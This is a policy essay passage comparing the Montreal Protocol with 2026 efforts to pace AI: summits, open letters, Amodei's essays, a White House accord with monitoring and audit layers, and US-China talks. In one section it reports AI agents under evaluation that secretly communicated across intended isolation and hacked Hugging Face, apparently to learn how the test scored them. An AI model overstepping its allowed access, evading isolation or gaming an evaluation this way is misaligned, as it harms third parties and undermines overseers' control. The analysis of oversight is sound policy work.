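In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the Antarctic loss. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required them to stop.

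The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Montreal Protocol, although they had opposite ideas of a good society and had spent forty years preparing for war with each other. They only needed to agree that they did not want to lose the ozone layer.

Fear of skin cancer does not explain why nearly every country joined and then complied, since each would have enjoyed the same protection if the others had done the work. The negotiators dealt with this through incentives:

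- Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so outsiders lost more customers and suppliers with each country that joined.
- Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. From 1990 rich countries also paid the extra costs of switching through a special fund, and China and India joined only after the others had agreed to create it.
- Members could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a large majority vote, without ratifying a new agreement each time.

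The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade measures made joining worthwhile for each country once enough others had joined. In terms of the earlier pay-off examples, the measures turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

Commercial interest may have helped too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for years and then supported international limits in 1986. It expected American regulation anyway, could develop substitutes, and earned only a small part of its revenue from CFCs. Historians disagree about how much each of these factors mattered compared with the scientific evidence.

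Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the treaty controls, and the ozone layer is recovering. Scientists have also been able to detect cheating. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one CFC. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

Efforts to limit AI lack two of these advantages. Secret training runs can't be detected by sampling the air, as CFC emissions can, and powerful AI is central to OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, while CFCs were a sideline for DuPont. The treaty is still a strong counterexample to the general claim that rivals need a shared vision before they accept binding limits.

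### Four AI summits

Governments have held four large international summits on AI since 2023, each ending with a joint text. None of the texts is legally binding.

| Summit | Hope | Harm | Who signed | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Greater wellbeing, peace and prosperity | Serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Joint research on safety and more summits |
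| Seoul, May 2024 | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Severe risks from the most capable models | Leaders of ten countries and the European Union, without China | Cooperation between national safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI "for people and the planet" | Inequality and energy use, with little on catastrophe | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | A platform for AI in the public interest |
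| New Delhi, February 2026 | Welfare and happiness for all | A general wish for secure and trustworthy AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary projects to share AI tools |

The Bletchley text was unusually direct about danger. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for protection when they raise concerns, quotes its warning about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Roughly three times as many governments signed the New Delhi text, which contains much less about catastrophe. This suggests that a hopeful text can attract signatures by committing governments to very little. It does not prove that hope attracts more signatures than fear, because the later hosts also invited more countries and chose broader themes.

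Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration in Paris, despite its hopeful wording. Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American government had its own positive vision of AI. Its vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and warned against excessive regulation.

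Companies made the most demanding promise. In Seoul, 16 of them, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The companies set the levels themselves, and no government can penalise a company for breaking the promise.

Bletchley also had practical effects, as Britain and the United States announced institutes to test AI and governments supported an international scientific report on AI's risks. But the American institute, which has since changed its name twice, shows how quickly such effects can fade. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), by November 2026 it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

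### Statements that ask for something and statements that don't

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was partly meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously, and it may well have done so. But the companies went on building more capable systems, since it set out no particular action for them to take.

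DailyAI's *Tech companies sign letter to “Build AI for a Better Future”* describes a letter of about 100 words that technology companies signed the following year, in which they promised to build AI that would contribute to a better future for humanity. A company could sign it without changing any product or plan. One critic called it "PR junk" and another "totally vacuous".

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 demands the prohibition described in the previous section. Its introduction says AI tools may bring health and prosperity, but it mostly lists harms, from unemployment to extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories soon after the statement appeared. The heads of the leading AI companies, who would have had to stop work, were not among them.

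A text's tone therefore seems to matter less than what it requires of those who sign it. Company leaders signed a frightening sentence in 2023 that required nothing of them, but did not sign a 2025 demand to stop. By the summer of 2026, some of them were willing to ask for limits on the whole industry.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would score them.

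On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures at the letter's release, and the software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that both senior executives and junior staff signed.

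The letter opens with the hope that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but does not describe that future. It then discusses the possibility that companies will soon automate AI research, with effects that are hard to predict. The signatories say that realising AI's potential may require "the option to buy time" for security and oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked for tools that would make a pause possible but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not ask for a pause itself.

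That modest request helps explain why people who disagreed about much else could sign. The Next Web noted that the same laboratories had championed openness only days before. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign July's letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall such a model once it is public, so widespread release would make it harder to control the pace of frontier development. The companies had no common view on open release, and the employees' letter did not require one.

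The break-in may not have caused the letter, although CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presents them together. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, eight days before the letter appeared. The letter's organisers had to agree on a text and collect more than a thousand signatures across rival firms, so they may have started before 20 July. Even if the letter would have appeared anyway, the break-in could have persuaded more people to sign it.

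thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter noticeably raised his hope that humanity would survive, partly because it showed how much support such a request could get. In his case, at least, the hope came after evidence that rivals could act together.

### Amodei's change of mind and the replies to it

The state legislators who led the writing of three AI safety laws applied pressure next. In a statement of 3 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, saying that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

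Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* nine days later. He begins with cures, abundance and democracy, as he did in 2024, but says two other things convinced him to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a group of agents pursued goals nobody had given them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

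His hopes had barely changed in two years, so they cannot by themselves explain why he changed his mind in September. They may still have been necessary, since someone who expected nothing good from AI would want to stop it rather than control its pace. He also gives a practical reason for the timing. He argues that developers could not have used extra time well in 2023 because models were too weak to reveal the problems that matter, while current ones are a "gold mine" for safety research.

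Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, as the first section described. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India. Withholding them would protect customers from a dangerous model but not from an accident inside the laboratory, where the July attack began. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

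Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants chip controls and measures to stop Chinese companies copying American models, as the Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

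By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In the second part of his essay, Amodei describes an incentive that spreads such practices without any agreement between companies. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. If he is right, a company can adopt a rival's precautions to hire better engineers.

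The mechanism has limits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some recruits name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts talent. He also objects that Anthropic leads by example only by joining the race to build superintelligence. And he complains that Amodei feels obliged to open each essay with AI's great potential and asserts, without argument, that careful work will make AI turn out well.

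### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that reflects the administration's preferred term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. It opens with the wish to build "a positive future for the American people and the world". Each company then commits itself to four layers of control:

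1. It monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and ensures that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

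The accord's opening could introduce almost any policy, but the clause about hacking is much more specific. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects the clause to incidents that companies had disclosed in the preceding months. This recognised harm seems to have shaped the companies' promises more than the positive vision in the opening did.

The accord sets no limit on the pace of AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that reading, the White House encouraged the companies to keep going and wanted them to sound hopeful.

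Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, so each company can hire its own auditor, and two audits may be hard to compare. The accord also does not require auditors to have the employee-like access that Amodei wants for evaluators. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes concern in a report that the government depends on the companies to assess their own systems. The state of the federal testing institute makes that concern more serious.

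A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can gradually shape what courts and regulators expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. If an unaudited model caused serious damage in 2028, for example, a victim's lawyer could point out that six leading companies had considered audits necessary two years earlier. The signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law.

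Officials and company representatives met on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by the January deadline. These deadlines are more useful than the accord's general language because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. Outsiders will learn much less about the quality of the audits unless the companies publish the results.

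### Washington and Beijing

In May 2026, American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI since 2024. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) says the dialogue will cover both risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November.

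On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, explained why the United States wanted AI talks with China. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. His argument is for cooperating against common dangers while each side still wants a different future.

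Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a broader and vaguer Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

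Here two rivals have converged on human control, the kind of simple principle that the first section suggested as a focal point. It is closer to a process vision than to an end-state vision. It had also served as a focal point in November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new promise requires little of either government, because neither has said that it wants machines to command its army, and neither has offered to let the other inspect its weapons.

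Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and several allies, including Japan and Britain, took a further step in Pax Silica, an initiative to protect their supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that the members agreed to treat the security of these supplies as a shared responsibility, strengthen safeguards against theft, and form working groups. They were worried about economic coercion and competition with China. This shared fear brought them closer together and pushed them further from China, much as the first step of Amodei's entente strategy would.

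### Other explanations for 2026

Hope, alarm about AI and ordinary self-interest could each explain much of what happened. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it asked the industry to slow down. Karpf argues that Anthropic was also winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row, and objects to letting the industry police itself. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. Amodei says openly that pacing should not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead. But a company seeking investment has reasons not to tell investors that its product might escape control, and evaluators inside the company could find things that would hurt its share price.

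The companies may have wanted to avoid stricter laws. Voluntary audits let a company show it is acting while keeping control of the details. A New York legislator told Axios that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. How the companies lobby on the laws Amodei proposed in November would show their motives better than the accord does. Political pressure may have influenced the White House too, since Trump dismissed a slowdown and within weeks presided over a promise of audits.

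The events of 2026 also fit the explanation Axios gave in July, that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. If several company leaders already wanted to slow down for their own reasons, the letter and the essay helped mainly by making that wish public. Altman said at the time that he had been discussing the need to slow down. In that case, neither a hopeful vision nor a frightening one would have been necessary, as long as each leader could see that the others were willing.

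Trade may also explain the agreements with China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the September channel alongside military and trade talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the year's earlier meetings produced a framework for tariff cuts and an extended trade truce. China wanted to stop further American limits on chip exports, and an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought China's best chance was to stay on good terms with Trump. Cooperating on AI risks let both leaders show goodwill without giving up much, and the Shenzhen meeting brought no major breakthrough.

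The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the two governments still warn each other about AI incidents after it lapses, they are probably keeping that agreement because of the danger itself, but if they stop as soon as the tariffs return, trade was more likely the reason.
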